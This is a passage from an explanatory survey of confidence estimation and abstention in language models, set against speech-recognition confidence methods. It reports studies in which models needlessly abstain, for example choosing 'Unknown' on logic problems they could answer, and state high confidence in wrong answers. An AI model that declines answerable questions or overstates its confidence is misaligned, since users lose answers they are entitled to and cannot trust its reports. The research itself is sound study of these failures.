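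Such a pathway competes with the answer, as a garbage model competes with a word. But it responds to how familiar the name is, which is only indirect evidence about the answer. A speech recogniser compares its garbage model with the whole word by how well each fits the sound.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured the competition directly in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For each question, they took the model's scores just before its first token and computed a margin:

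margin = highest score of a token that starts an answer − highest score of a token that starts an abstention

In 97.6% of cases, the sign of the margin matched what the model then did. The margin also separated answerable from unanswerable questions better than chance for every model on all three datasets, with discrimination between 0.64 and 0.91. The models therefore had information about answerability even when they answered unanswerable questions.

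To find out where the margin comes from, the researchers put an adjustable gate on each component of the network. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, first while pushing all the gates to open and then while pushing them all to close. They classed components whose gates stayed closed despite the pressure to open as promoting abstention, and those whose gates stayed open despite the pressure to close as promoting an answer. Together these made up about 5% of the components in a typical model. Those promoting an answer tended to be in earlier layers, while those promoting abstention came later and often failed to reverse the margin.

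Strengthening either group by a factor of up to three moved the models along a familiar trade-off:

| Change | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Stronger abstention components | 19.7% | 41.5% |
| Stronger answer components | 41.8% | 21.0% |

A recogniser's entry penalty has the same effect, but the match is imperfect. The models still answered some unanswerable questions even when the abstention components were multiplied by 1,000. Removing the answer components should have led to more abstention, but it mostly turned abstentions into answers. These components seem to help the model tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones, as well as pushing it to answer.

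Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small classifier on the contributions of these components. It chose correctly between answering and abstaining for 81.4% of questions, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin. It declined 12.7% of answerable questions, down from 32.0%. If the test contained equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, as the reported rates imply, it still answered about 24.5% of the unanswerable ones, down from 29.6%. Most of the gain therefore came from fewer needless abstentions. The experiments also don't cover wrong answers to answerable questions.

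### When the prompt offers "Unknown"

A developer can also add a competitor in the prompt, by listing "Unknown" among the possible answers. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite with 1,000 logic problems. Each problem gave some facts and a conclusion that was either true or false, so "Unknown" was never correct. With "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it for 34.5% of the problems, and average accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. GPT-5.4-nano was affected most, choosing it for 69.4% of the problems in the harder of the two problem sets. The option had little effect on ordinary multiple-choice questions with four answers.

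Ling and colleagues then removed the option and asked the models the abandoned problems again. The models got about 66% right, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers conclude that the models could answer these problems but declined to. The result supports only the weaker claim that the models could answer some of them, because a model that knew a third of the answers and guessed the rest would get 67% right.

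The abstentions were also far from random. Without the option, the models got about 79% of all the problems right. The reported averages imply that, with it, they were right on about 91% of the problems they still answered. "Unknown" therefore behaved like a garbage model with too low an entry penalty, which takes most of the doubtful cases and many good ones. In 40.6% of the abstentions, a classifier that read the model's written reasoning found that it led to the correct answer.

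When the researchers replaced the label "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the share of problems on which the models chose that option changed by at most 6.2 percentage points. One model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". Ling and colleagues read this as a sign that models imitate the form of abstention instead of expressing real doubt. But "true" and "false" already cover every definite answer, so a model could reasonably infer that a third option means "neither".

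The tendency depends on the model's training and size. The smaller Gemma 4 models chose "Unknown" more often after being trained to follow instructions than before. In the versions with 26 and 31 billion parameters, this difference was mostly gone.

### One bias for different kinds of question

If a language model chooses "Unknown" too often, a developer with access to its scores can subtract a fixed amount from that option's score, just as a speech engineer raises a garbage model's entry penalty. A language model can therefore have one part of a garbage model, an option that competes with the answers and has an adjustable bias. But it is hard to choose one bias for questions that are unanswerable for different reasons.

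In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) tested a fixed bias on LLaVA 1.6, a model that answers questions about images. Each test item paired a solvable multiple-choice question, which the model had to answer, with an unsolvable one, on which it had to abstain. They compared the bias with steering, which strengthens internal features linked to abstention and weakens those linked to answering. They also tried rejecting answers when the entropy of the model's token probabilities was too high. They chose the settings for all three methods on separate data.

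| Method | Correct option missing | Options don't fit the question | Question doesn't fit the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 24.6% | 37.2% | 53.4% |
| Fixed bias | 37.5% | 43.5% | 39.6% |
| Steering | 30.2% | 45.5% | 57.6% |
| Entropy threshold | 40.3% | 49.4% | 54.4% |

The fixed bias helped when the problem was in the answer options but made the model much worse at detecting questions that didn't fit the image. Steering was the best of the three methods at detecting those questions and the weakest when the correct option was missing.

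Speech engineers can treat all stray speech as one class because it all falls outside the same short word list, and they can record more of it from real callers. Unanswerable questions have no such boundary, because whether a question is answerable can depend on what a particular model learned, on the date, or on one missing number. A set of unanswerable questions collected for one model may therefore not suit another.

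Hasanov and colleagues found a similar limit with text. They used unanswerable maths problems to identify abstention features in Qwen3.5-2B, a small language model. On maths problems from AbstentionBench, steering with these features raised the model's abstention rate on unanswerable problems from 71.0% to 88.2%, while its accuracy on answerable ones fell from 71.3% to 69.2%. But on questions that require combining facts from several documents, steering did worse than a simple baseline. They suggest this is because the features capture problems already visible in the prompt, while a missing link between documents becomes apparent only once the model tries to combine them.

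## Do a language model's own signals show when it is wrong?

An "I don't know" option mainly helps with questions that have no answer. A language model can also give a wrong answer to an ordinary question. Researchers try to catch these errors with a confidence measure, which they can build from five main signals:

| Signal | Calculation | Extra cost | Closest speech method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | Product or average of the token probabilities | Almost none | Softmax score of an end-to-end recogniser |
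| Sampled agreement | How often repeated answers have the same meaning | Several more answers | Word posterior from a lattice |
| Self-evaluation | Probability of "true" when a prompt asks the model to check its answer | One more query | Verification after the search |
| Stated confidence | A number or hedging words in the response | A few tokens | None |
| Activation probe | Output of a classifier that reads the network's internal state | Marked answers for training, then almost none | Confidence classifier |

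Most studies report discrimination, for which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### The probability of the wording

Sequence probability is biased against long answers (*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, 2026), so researchers usually average the tokens' log probabilities.

The average still mixes doubt about the facts with doubt about the wording. Suppose one model always names Paris as the capital of France, but writes "Paris" 40% of the time, "It's Paris" 35% and "The capital is Paris" 25%. Another writes "Paris" 40% of the time and otherwise names other cities. Both give "Paris" a probability of 40%, although only the second varies its answer. This is much less of a problem for recognisers, because they have to match the speaker's exact wording.

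Reasoning models complicate this because they write out long working before they answer, so most of their tokens belong to the working. On maths problems, *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) reports that confidence computed from the full text differed from accuracy by 32.7 to 42.4 percentage points on average. Counting the tokens on which two models strongly disagreed reduced the gap to 13.0 points. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) tested a measure based on the gaps between token scores in five recent models. Its discrimination averaged 0.666 between answers to different questions and 0.615 between answers to the same question.

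### Adding up answers by meaning

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with wording by adding up probabilities by meaning, as a travel system can do with "November seven" and "November seventh". Their method samples ten answers to a question, and a language model then groups them. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question. Semantic entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over the meanings:

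P(meaning) = sum of P(wording) over all wordings with that meaning

semantic entropy = −sum of P(meaning) · log P(meaning) over all meanings

A simpler version, which performed about as well, ignores the token probabilities and counts the answers in each group. Suppose someone asks where a chemist was born, and two models each give ten answers:

| Ten answers | Entropy of wordings | Entropy of meanings |
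|---|---|---|
| "Riga" (3), "In Riga" (2), "It was Riga" (2), "She was born in Riga" (1), "Her birthplace was Riga" (1), "The city of Riga" (1) | 1.70 | 0 |
| "Riga" (3), "In Riga" (2), "It was Riga" (1), "Vilnius" (2), "In Vilnius" (1), "Tallinn" (1) | 1.70 | 0.90 |

In the second row, the shares of the three cities are 60%, 30% and 10%, so the entropy of meanings is −(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.90, using natural logarithms. The entropy of wordings is the same in both rows, so it can't distinguish a model that always names one city from one that switches among three.

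The 60% for Riga corresponds to the 70% for "Austin" in the earlier lattice, which the forward-backward algorithm computed by summing over every path containing the word. But sampling covers only the answers drawn, and an answer with a probability of 5% has a 60% chance of not appearing in ten samples.

Semantic entropy had an average discrimination of 0.790 across 30 combinations of tasks and models, compared with 0.691 for an entropy measure that ignored meaning. The models were versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, which are now old.

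The result depends on how the system groups the answers. In one of Farquhar's examples, the method put "1 October 1998" and "1998" in different groups, so a correct answer got high entropy. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) instead grouped answers by whether they state the same fact. Average discrimination across 18 combinations of models and datasets rose from 0.610 to 0.726.

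Sampling also multiplies the computation needed for each answer. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) avoids this by training a classifier to predict semantic entropy from the model's internal state, so one run is enough.

### Asking the model to check its answer

In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues proposed P(True), a method that shows a model its own answer, often beside other answers it has sampled, and asks whether that answer is true. The model's confidence is the probability it assigns to "true". They also trained a model to predict whether it would answer a question correctly.

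P(True)'s results vary widely. Farquhar and colleagues measured a discrimination of 0.698. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reported 0.920 for a DeepSeek model and 0.959 for Claude Sonnet on 99 trivia questions, though the DeepSeek figure rests on only nine errors. On questions about the contents of tables, *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) found values between 0.51 and 0.61 for three models. One of them, a Gemini model, scored 0.507 with P(True) but 0.812 when it simply stated its confidence.

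A speech verifier uses a second model to score the same sound, whereas P(True) uses the same network to answer and to check the answer. If that network misreads a table when answering, it may misread it again when checking.

### Confidence in numbers and words

A developer can also ask the model for a confidence between 0 and 100, or look for words such as "probably" in its answer. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, compared these signals with token probability in 80 models on multiple-choice exam questions. They used another language model as a judge to turn the hedging words into a score, which separated right answers from wrong ones about 10% better than the next best signal. Part of this advantage comes from small models that ignored the instructions. The judge rated their badly formed responses as highly uncertain,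 and many of those responses were wrong.

Discrimination was also more than 10% higher on subjects that require reasoning, such as maths and physics, than on subjects that require knowledge, such as law and history. A model's calibration barely predicted its discrimination, especially when its confidence was judged from hedging words.

On factual questions, stated confidence partly reflects how famous the subject is. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) reports that models typically rated their confidence 5 for famous subjects and 3 for obscure ones, with little variation within each group. For obscure subjects, the correlation between confidence and knowing the particular fact was only 0.13. Claude's confidence followed fame and knowledge about equally, while confidence in GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama followed fame more closely. This fits Anthropic's finding that a pathway in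 Claude 3.5 Haiku responds to familiar names.

Longer reasoning can make a model's stated confidence more reliable, even on simple facts. In *Read Your Own Mind* (2025), a DeepSeek reasoning model's stated confidence became about as reliable as semantic entropy when the researchers forced it to reason for longer. A separate model that read only the written reasoning estimated confidence equally well, so the useful information was in the text. But reasoning does not always help. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), which compared the confidence that models stated before and after solving a problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6's calibration was slightly worse afterwards on trivia and much worse on logic.

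Frontier models with very different accuracy can also state nearly the same confidence. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested several of them with a quiz that required reading values from chart images. GPT-5.6-sol's average stated confidence was 97.9 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 97.8, but GPT-5.6-sol got 97.1% of the answers right and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 84.3%.

Stated confidence works better when combined with sampling. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three open reasoning models on 17 tasks. They measured agreement as the share of samples that gave the most common answer, and averaged the stated confidence over those samples. They then took the mean of the two as a combined score.

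| Signal | Samples | Maths | Other sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Combined | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Combined | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Combining agreement between samples with the model's stated confidence worked better with two samples than either signal alone did with eight. Agreement between two samples can only be 50% or 100%, so many answers tie, and the stated confidence can rank the tied answers. Kemp and Schaaf's speech classifier likewise did best when it combined signals with different weaknesses.

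### Reading the model's internal state

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes a network's internal values as input. The simplest kind is a logistic regression, like the one Gillick and colleagues used for recognised words, except that it uses thousands of internal values from one token instead of their five signals. The probe adds almost no computation, but a developer needs access to the network and a set of answers marked right or wrong.

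Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, trained such a probe on trivia questions for Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model. The probe reads the state after the model has finished its reasoning and before it writes the answer. They then tested it on other sets of factual questions:

| Measure | Question set | Stated confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | EntityQuestions | 0.812 | 0.913 |
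| Discrimination | NQ-open | 0.705 | 0.826 |
| Average gap from accuracy | EntityQuestions | 52.9 points | 1.4 points |
| Average gap from accuracy | NQ-open | 43.6 points | 7.8 points |

The probe's advantage over stated confidence shrinks on very hard questions. On a set where a smaller model, Ministral-3-8B, got only 6% right, the probe's discrimination was 0.628, compared with 0.531 for stated confidence.

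The probe mostly separates questions the model can answer from those it can't. When Xi and colleagues compared only right and wrong answers to the same question, discrimination fell to 0.650 for Qwen and 0.637 for Ministral. Choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score was about as accurate as taking a majority vote. A system can still use the probe to decide whether to answer, but it gains little from using it to choose among its own answers.

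### Finding doubtful names in a long answer

A long answer can contain dozens of facts, and a single score for all of it doesn't show which are wrong. Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies into separate claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and computed each claim's semantic entropy from new answers to its questions. This takes several model calls per claim.

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the word confidence of speech recognition. It trained probes to score every token as the model writes it. For training data, Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for each name, date and citation in the models' answers and marked the unsupported ones. An item's score is the highest score among its tokens, because only some of them may be wrong, such as the last digits in "born in 2002".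 Oneață and colleagues had similarly found that a word's least certain token was a better guide than the average.

The table gives discrimination for Llama 3.3 70B. The adapted probe also makes small changes to the network to improve detection.

| Text | Average token probability | Semantic entropy | Simple probe | Adapted probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.706 | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
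| Long medical answers | 0.645 | 0.604 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.812 | 0.810 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| Maths solutions | 0.780 | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

The probes had no medical or maths examples in training, so their results on these texts suggest that they learned something more general than which names are suspicious. However, for a smaller Llama model, probes trained only on trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long text than probes trained on long text.

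In long factual answers, the adapted probe caught 72% of the invented items at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the genuine ones. If an answer contained 100 items and 10 were invented, the probe would flag about 7 invented items and 9 genuine ones. Some of the probe's apparent mistakes may be errors in Claude's marking. In a test with deliberately altered text, Claude found 80.6% of the planted errors and wrongly marked 15.8% of the unchanged items.

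Obeso and colleagues also used the probe to stop an answer and replace it with "I don't know" when any token scored too high. This made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing errors by a worthwhile amount meant losing about half of the correct answers. Some errors have no single token to flag. For example, an answer may name a real scientist and a real prize but be wrong that the scientist won it.

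### When every sample contains the same mistake

When a speech recogniser outputs "Boston", its acoustic score measures how well that word fits the audio, and a garbage model can show that nothing in the vocabulary fits well. A language model that answers from memory has only the question, which contains no evidence that the answer is Riga rather than Vilnius. Its signals can measure how strongly the network favours an answer, but they can't check that answer against anything outside the network. If training has taught the model something false, every answer sampled from it may repeat the error.

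To measure how much this matters, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, drew 15 samples for each science or trivia question and separated errors that appeared in all 15 from errors that varied. The table shows how well each signal separated right answers from each kind of error, averaged over four models and two question sets. The researchers trained each probe on one question set and tested it on the other.

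| Signal | Errors that vary | Errors that every sample repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Probe plus a probe on a second model | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Semantic entropy's failure follows almost directly from its definition. If all the samples give the same wrong answer, the entropy is at its minimum, so a right answer can hardly score better. The other signals don't have this built-in limit, but they got worse too. Larger models made fewer of the errors that vary between samples, while the number of repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Koenecke and colleagues found Whisper's invented text by running it twice, a method that also misses errors that repeat.

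Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reworded each question about ten ways instead of only resampling the answer, then sorted the wrong answers of two models. For 62% of the errors, some rewording produced the right answer. Another 36% persisted in every version, and the model never expressed doubt. When one version of the instructions invited the model to say "I don't know", the share of these persistent, confident errors fell to 4%, because the model now expressed doubt in at least one version.

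Seven uncertainty-based detectors missed an average of 34.2% of persistent errors before the invitation and 50.4% of the few that remained after it, though results varied widely between detectors. Among uncertainty-based detectors, those that used the model's internal state did best on persistent errors, and those that relied on its words did worst.

A second model can supply some of the missing evidence. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error in every sample. A probe on a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model was better at telling the 7-billion version's right answers from its wrong ones than a probe on the smaller model itself (0.869 compared with 0.825), and adding the smaller model's probe did not help.

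Obeso and colleagues found that when a probe trained on one model was used to judge another model's text, its score usually dropped by only 0.02 to 0.04. *Grounding Probes* (2026) detects hallucinations entirely from the internal states of a separate observer model. Much of the signal may therefore come from conflicts between the text and what the model reading it has learned, rather than from uncertainty specific to the model that wrote it. These probes could still miss a falsehood that is common in training data, because both models may have learned it.

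Maths gives a model more to check, because a wrong step can conflict with the rest of the working. This may be one reason Tao and colleagues found better signals in subjects that require reasoning.

### Checking the answer against documents

Many systems search a collection of documents and add the results to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The model then has evidence in its input, as a speech recogniser does, but the usual signals don't reliably reflect that evidence.

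*Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) found that adding almost any document made two older models appear more certain. For Mistral 7B, average semantic entropy on one set of questions was 5.66 without a document, 3.73 with an irrelevant one and 3.26 with one that contained the answer. The irrelevant document lowered entropy by about 80% as much as the one with the answer. Uncertainty usually fell even when a model kept a wrong answer that the document contradicted.

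They then added an explicit comparison. A separate model scores from 0 to 1 how well the document supports the answer, and the system multiplies the original uncertainty U by a factor that depends mainly on this score:

adjusted U = U × (1.2 − 0.05 × agreement − 0.05 × support for old answer − 0.9 × support for new answer)

The old answer is the one the model gave without the document, and agreement measures whether the two answers mean the same. The factor is 0.2 if the model keeps its answer and the document fully supports it, and 1.15 if the document gives no support. For Llama 2, applying this factor raised semantic entropy's discrimination from 0.675 to 0.759 on one question set, 0.734 to 0.798 on another and 0.638 to 0.725 on a third. Like the acoustic score, the support score compares the output with the input. It also assumes that the document is correct.

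The method can only use evidence the search finds. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that models were very well calibrated when they had at least one helpful document and less well calibrated when they had none. Unhelpful documents also made models fail on questions they could answer without any documents.

Current frontier models still have trouble finding the evidence. Sánchez gave six of them tools to search a synthetic collection of financial documents and asked them 41 questions about it. The models got 83% to 89% right when the collection contained only the documents needed for the answer, and 67% to 81% when it also contained others. An automatic grader produced these figures, and Sánchez found that some of the study's conclusions depended on how it marked answers. Sánchez reports that the models stated the same confidence whether they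 were right or wrong. The study recommends that models link every claim to a source so that the person who signs the report can check it.

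## What can recalibration repair?

On Sánchez's chart-reading quiz, Gemini 3.1 Pro stated an average confidence of 97.8 but got 84.3% of the answers right. A developer who has marked enough of its answers as right or wrong can recalibrate the confidence by replacing 97.8 with about 84%. Recalibration makes the confidence match the accuracy, but it can't identify which answers are wrong if the model stated the same confidence for all of them. By 2008 speech researchers were recalibrating recognisers' scores, and they partly overcame this limit by adding other information.

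### Two measures of calibration

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual measure for language models. It sorts the outputs into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. *SupportCal* (2026), which deals with calibration when nobody has marked any answers, uses ten bins of equal width:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of outputs in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

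Speech evaluations more often use normalised cross entropy (NCE). It compares the scores with a baseline that gives every output the same confidence, equal to the overall accuracy. If c is the confidence in an output, then:

H = −(sum of log c over right outputs) − (sum of log(1 − c) over wrong outputs)

NCE = (H of baseline − H of scores) / H of baseline

A wrong output with 99% confidence adds 4.6 to H, while one with 50% confidence adds 0.7. A few very confident errors can therefore make NCE negative.

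Suppose a recogniser outputs 100 words and gets 70 right. It gives 50 of them a confidence of 99%, and 45 of these are right. It gives the other 50 a confidence of 85%, and 25 of these are right. A correction based on the score alone changes 99% to 90% and 85% to 50%. Now suppose the second group consists of 25 short words, of which 5 are right, and 25 place names, of which 20 are right. A correction that also uses the kind of word can change the 85% to 20% for the short words and 80% for the place names.

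| Correction | ECE | NCE | EER |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 points | −0.23 | 30% |
| Uses the score | 0 | 0.17 | 30% |
| Uses the score and the kind of word | 0 | 0.32 | 24% |

To reach the equal error rate, the system accepts a random share of the words with the same score. Both corrections bring ECE to zero, but the second has a higher NCE because NCE also increases when scores separate right words from wrong ones.

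### Why the equal error rate stayed at 30%

Let f be any strictly increasing correction, meaning that the higher of two scores always stays higher. Then for every score c and threshold t:

c ≥ t exactly when f(c) ≥ f(t)

A system with threshold t on the old scores accepts the same outputs as one with threshold f(t) on the new scores. The possible combinations of false acceptance and false rejection rates are therefore the same as before, so the EER and discrimination can't change. The corrected scores still help someone who sets a break-even level in advance, like the telephone company in Colton's example.

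This argument applies only to a single correction of a single final score. It doesn't apply to the second correction in the example, which uses extra information and so can give different values to words that had the same score. It also may not apply to a correction inside the recogniser. An end-to-end recogniser may combine probabilities from several separately trained networks during its beam search, and an overconfident network then has too much influence. Lee and Chang (2021), in *Deep neural network calibration for E2E speech recognition system*, found that calibrating the networks could improve the search.

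### Correcting a recogniser from outside

Yu and colleagues studied how a company can improve the confidence scores from a speech recogniser it can't modify. The recogniser supplies a general-purpose score, and the company has some recordings from its own application with the recognised words marked right or wrong. The researchers trained three kinds of model to adjust the score: a maximum entropy model, an ordinary neural network and a deep belief network, which is a neural network that first learns its layers one at a time.

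When the only outcomes are right and wrong, a maximum entropy model has the same form as the logistic regression that Gillick and colleagues used. Standard training makes each signal's average under the model match its average in the data. Yu and colleagues added constraints on each signal's whole distribution, so the model could learn, for example, that accuracy changes little between scores of 20% and 50% and then rises quickly.

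Yu and colleagues significantly raised NCE and lowered the EER on a variety of tasks. A strictly increasing correction of the score alone could not have lowered the EER, but their models also used the distribution of words in the application and the rule coverage ratio, which reflects how much of the utterance the grammar's rules account for.

Information about words can help recalibration because a general-purpose score can't account for the peculiarities of an application. If a voicemail recogniser often writes a certain short word when a caller only breathes, labelled recordings will show that the word is less likely to be correct than its score suggests.

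A low rule coverage ratio suggests that an apparent spoken command may not be real. "Call Anna" is less likely to be a command when it is surrounded by a long stretch of other speech than when it is said alone.

Learning how much to trust each word takes more labeled data than fitting one curve from score to accuracy for all words, because most words are rare. A few thousand words of voicemail may contain a particular name once or not at all.

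Yu and Deng had already tried a similar correction on whole pieces of information. In *Semantic Confidence Calibration for Spoken Dialog Applications* (2008), they used only the recogniser's confidence in the whole item and its confidence in each word. The table shows how much each error measure fell, relative to its original value:

| Item | Mean squared error | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| ZIP code | 10.6% | 38.5% |
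| Date or time | 37.8% | 23.1% |

The correction could change the ranking because it combined several scores. For example, two ZIP codes may have the same overall confidence even though one contains a very doubtful digit. Mean squared error depends on the scores' values as well as their order. It improved most for dates and times, while the ranking improved most for ZIP codes, so a large gain in one doesn't imply a large gain in the other.

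Mehrabani, Thomson and Stern went further in *Practical Application of Domain Dependent Confidence Measurement for Spoken Language Understanding Systems* (2018) and built a separate confidence model for each of three kinds of question that a customer service line asks. They started with signals from the recogniser, including comparisons with a garbage model and with a free loop of phones, and then added others specific to the question. For account numbers, these included the number of digits and whether the caller had said "oh", which can mean zero or be an exclamation. For the other two kinds, they mainly added the score of the classifier that identified what the caller wanted.

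With the threshold set to reject 20% of utterances, the added signals cut errors among the accepted ones by 30% for "How may I help you?", 28% for account numbers and 72% for yes-or-no confirmations. Each model had 10,000 to 15,000 marked utterances, and with that much data, more complex classifiers did not do significantly better than a maximum entropy model.

### One temperature for a whole model

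The standard correction for language models is temperature scaling, which Oneață and colleagues also used on a recogniser. With scores z and a temperature T, the softmax becomes:

p(option) = exp(z of that option / T) / sum of exp(z / T) over all options

Developers choose T on marked examples so that confidence matches accuracy as closely as possible. A T above 1 lowers confidence, and a T below 1 raises it. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that a T of 3.3 worked best for Gemma 3 12B on two-choice questions about latitude. This T lowers a confidence of 99% to 80%.

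*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested the method on content moderation, where a model decides whether to flag a text as harmful. All six general-purpose models were overconfident, with best temperatures between 2.7 and 9.0. A single temperature per model cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. It didn't change the ranking or any of the decisions, so Llama 3.1 8B still flagged 85% of harmless texts.

The ranking determines how much a moderation service gains by sending doubtful cases to a person. Hu measured the error rate on the half of the texts about which each model was most confident:

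| Model | ECE before scaling | Error rate, all texts | Error rate, most confident half |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 12.7 points | 32.2% | 24.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16.8 points | 17.3% | 8.4% |

OLMo was better calibrated than Gemma, but declining half of the texts cut OLMo's error rate by less than a quarter, compared with about half for Gemma. Choosing a model for abstention by its ECE would have been a mistake here.

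*From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) reports the same pattern for yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. Higher temperatures lowered the ECE of a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model but barely changed its discrimination.

Temperature scaling keeps the order of the options within a question, but when there are more than two options it can change how questions rank by confidence. Suppose a model gives its answer to one question 60% and three alternatives 13.3% each. On a second question it gives its answer 55%, one alternative 44% and the other two 0.5% each. At a temperature of 2, the first answer falls to 41% and the second to 48%, because the higher temperature makes the probabilities more even and the first question has more alternatives with substantial probability. Such reordering is how temperature scaling could slightly improve discrimination in the speech experiments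 of Oneață and colleagues, but it can also make discrimination worse.

### Separate corrections for separate topics

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that one temperature can't fix errors that differ between topics. Suppose a model gives all its answers a confidence of 90% and is right 90% of the time in maths and 70% in law. With equal numbers of questions, a single correction lowers every confidence to 80%, which is too low for maths and too high for law. Correcting each topic separately leaves maths at 90% and lowers law to 70%. This also improves discrimination, because it ranks the maths answers above the law answers, just as using the kind of word improved it in the example of 100 words.

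Within law, however, every answer still has the same confidence. Each topic also needs its own marked answers, so a developer with a few hundred in total has to choose between one reliable correction for all topics and an unreliable correction for each.

The same trade-off applies to the shape of the correction. Temperature scaling fits one number, and Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve. Isotonic regression fits any step function that never decreases, so it can merge neighbouring scores and lose some of their order. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) warns that isotonic regression and similar methods tend to overfit on test sets of the size common in software engineering.

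Recalibration is also a useful check on more elaborate methods, since a simple correction might have produced some of their gains. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) applied this check to its own results on seven models. Two of the methods it tested kept their advantage after recalibration. A third, which steers the model's internal activity, kept its advantage only for Llama 3.3 70B.

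### What preference training does to confidence

Language models often need recalibration because of how developers turn them into assistants. A base model has only learned to predict text. Developers then train it further, partly on preferences. People or other models choose the better of two responses, and training makes responses like the chosen one more likely. In an early example, the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that the base model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions, but matched it much less well after further training.

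*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why a base model is calibrated. Suppose the model gives 70% of its probability to answers that share a meaning, but is right only 60% of the time in such cases. Lowering that probability would improve its predictions, which is what its training rewards. If the adjustment is easy to learn, the model should already have learned it. Preference training doesn't create this incentive, because it rewards the response people like better, however much probability the model gives it.

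The explanation only works if the model can tell, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. That is plausible when the question asks for a capital city, but not when it requires a long calculation. The researchers therefore expected base models to be calibrated when they answer directly, and predicted that either preference training or step-by-step reasoning could break that calibration.

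The researchers ran more than 650 tests on models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each question, they sampled 50 answers, grouped them by meaning, and took the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, whatever their size. Many models with further training were overconfident. Base models that reasoned step by step through maths problems were underconfident, because their most common answer was usually right even when it made up a modest share of the samples.

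Further training usually has several stages, so comparing a base model with a finished assistant doesn't show which stage worsens calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues examined the stages separately for one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. It stayed fairly well calibrated after training on example responses but became clearly miscalibrated after training on preferences. Xiao, Hou and colleagues suggest a mechanism in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025). If 70% of people prefer one response to another, training can push the model's preference for it well above 70%. This tendency then carries over to exam questions, where the model puts too much probability on one option whether or not it is right.

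More recent models have the same problem. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared the base and assistant versions of six Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models on exam questions. Average ECE, computed over all four options, rose from 6.2 points for the base models to 22.0 for the assistants. The increase ranged from 5 points for the largest Llama model to 36 for the smallest Gemma model. Most of the increase came from assistant training, but 2.7 points came from the chat format, which marks who wrote each part of the text.

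This led the researchers to test whether a model trusts an answer more when the format presents it as the model's own. They showed each model the same answers, once as its own and once as the user's, and asked for its confidence in three ways:

| Form of confidence | Extra confidence in "own" answer | Extra ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 15.8 points | 9.8 points |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 points | 17.9 points |
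| Words from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 points | 26.1 points |

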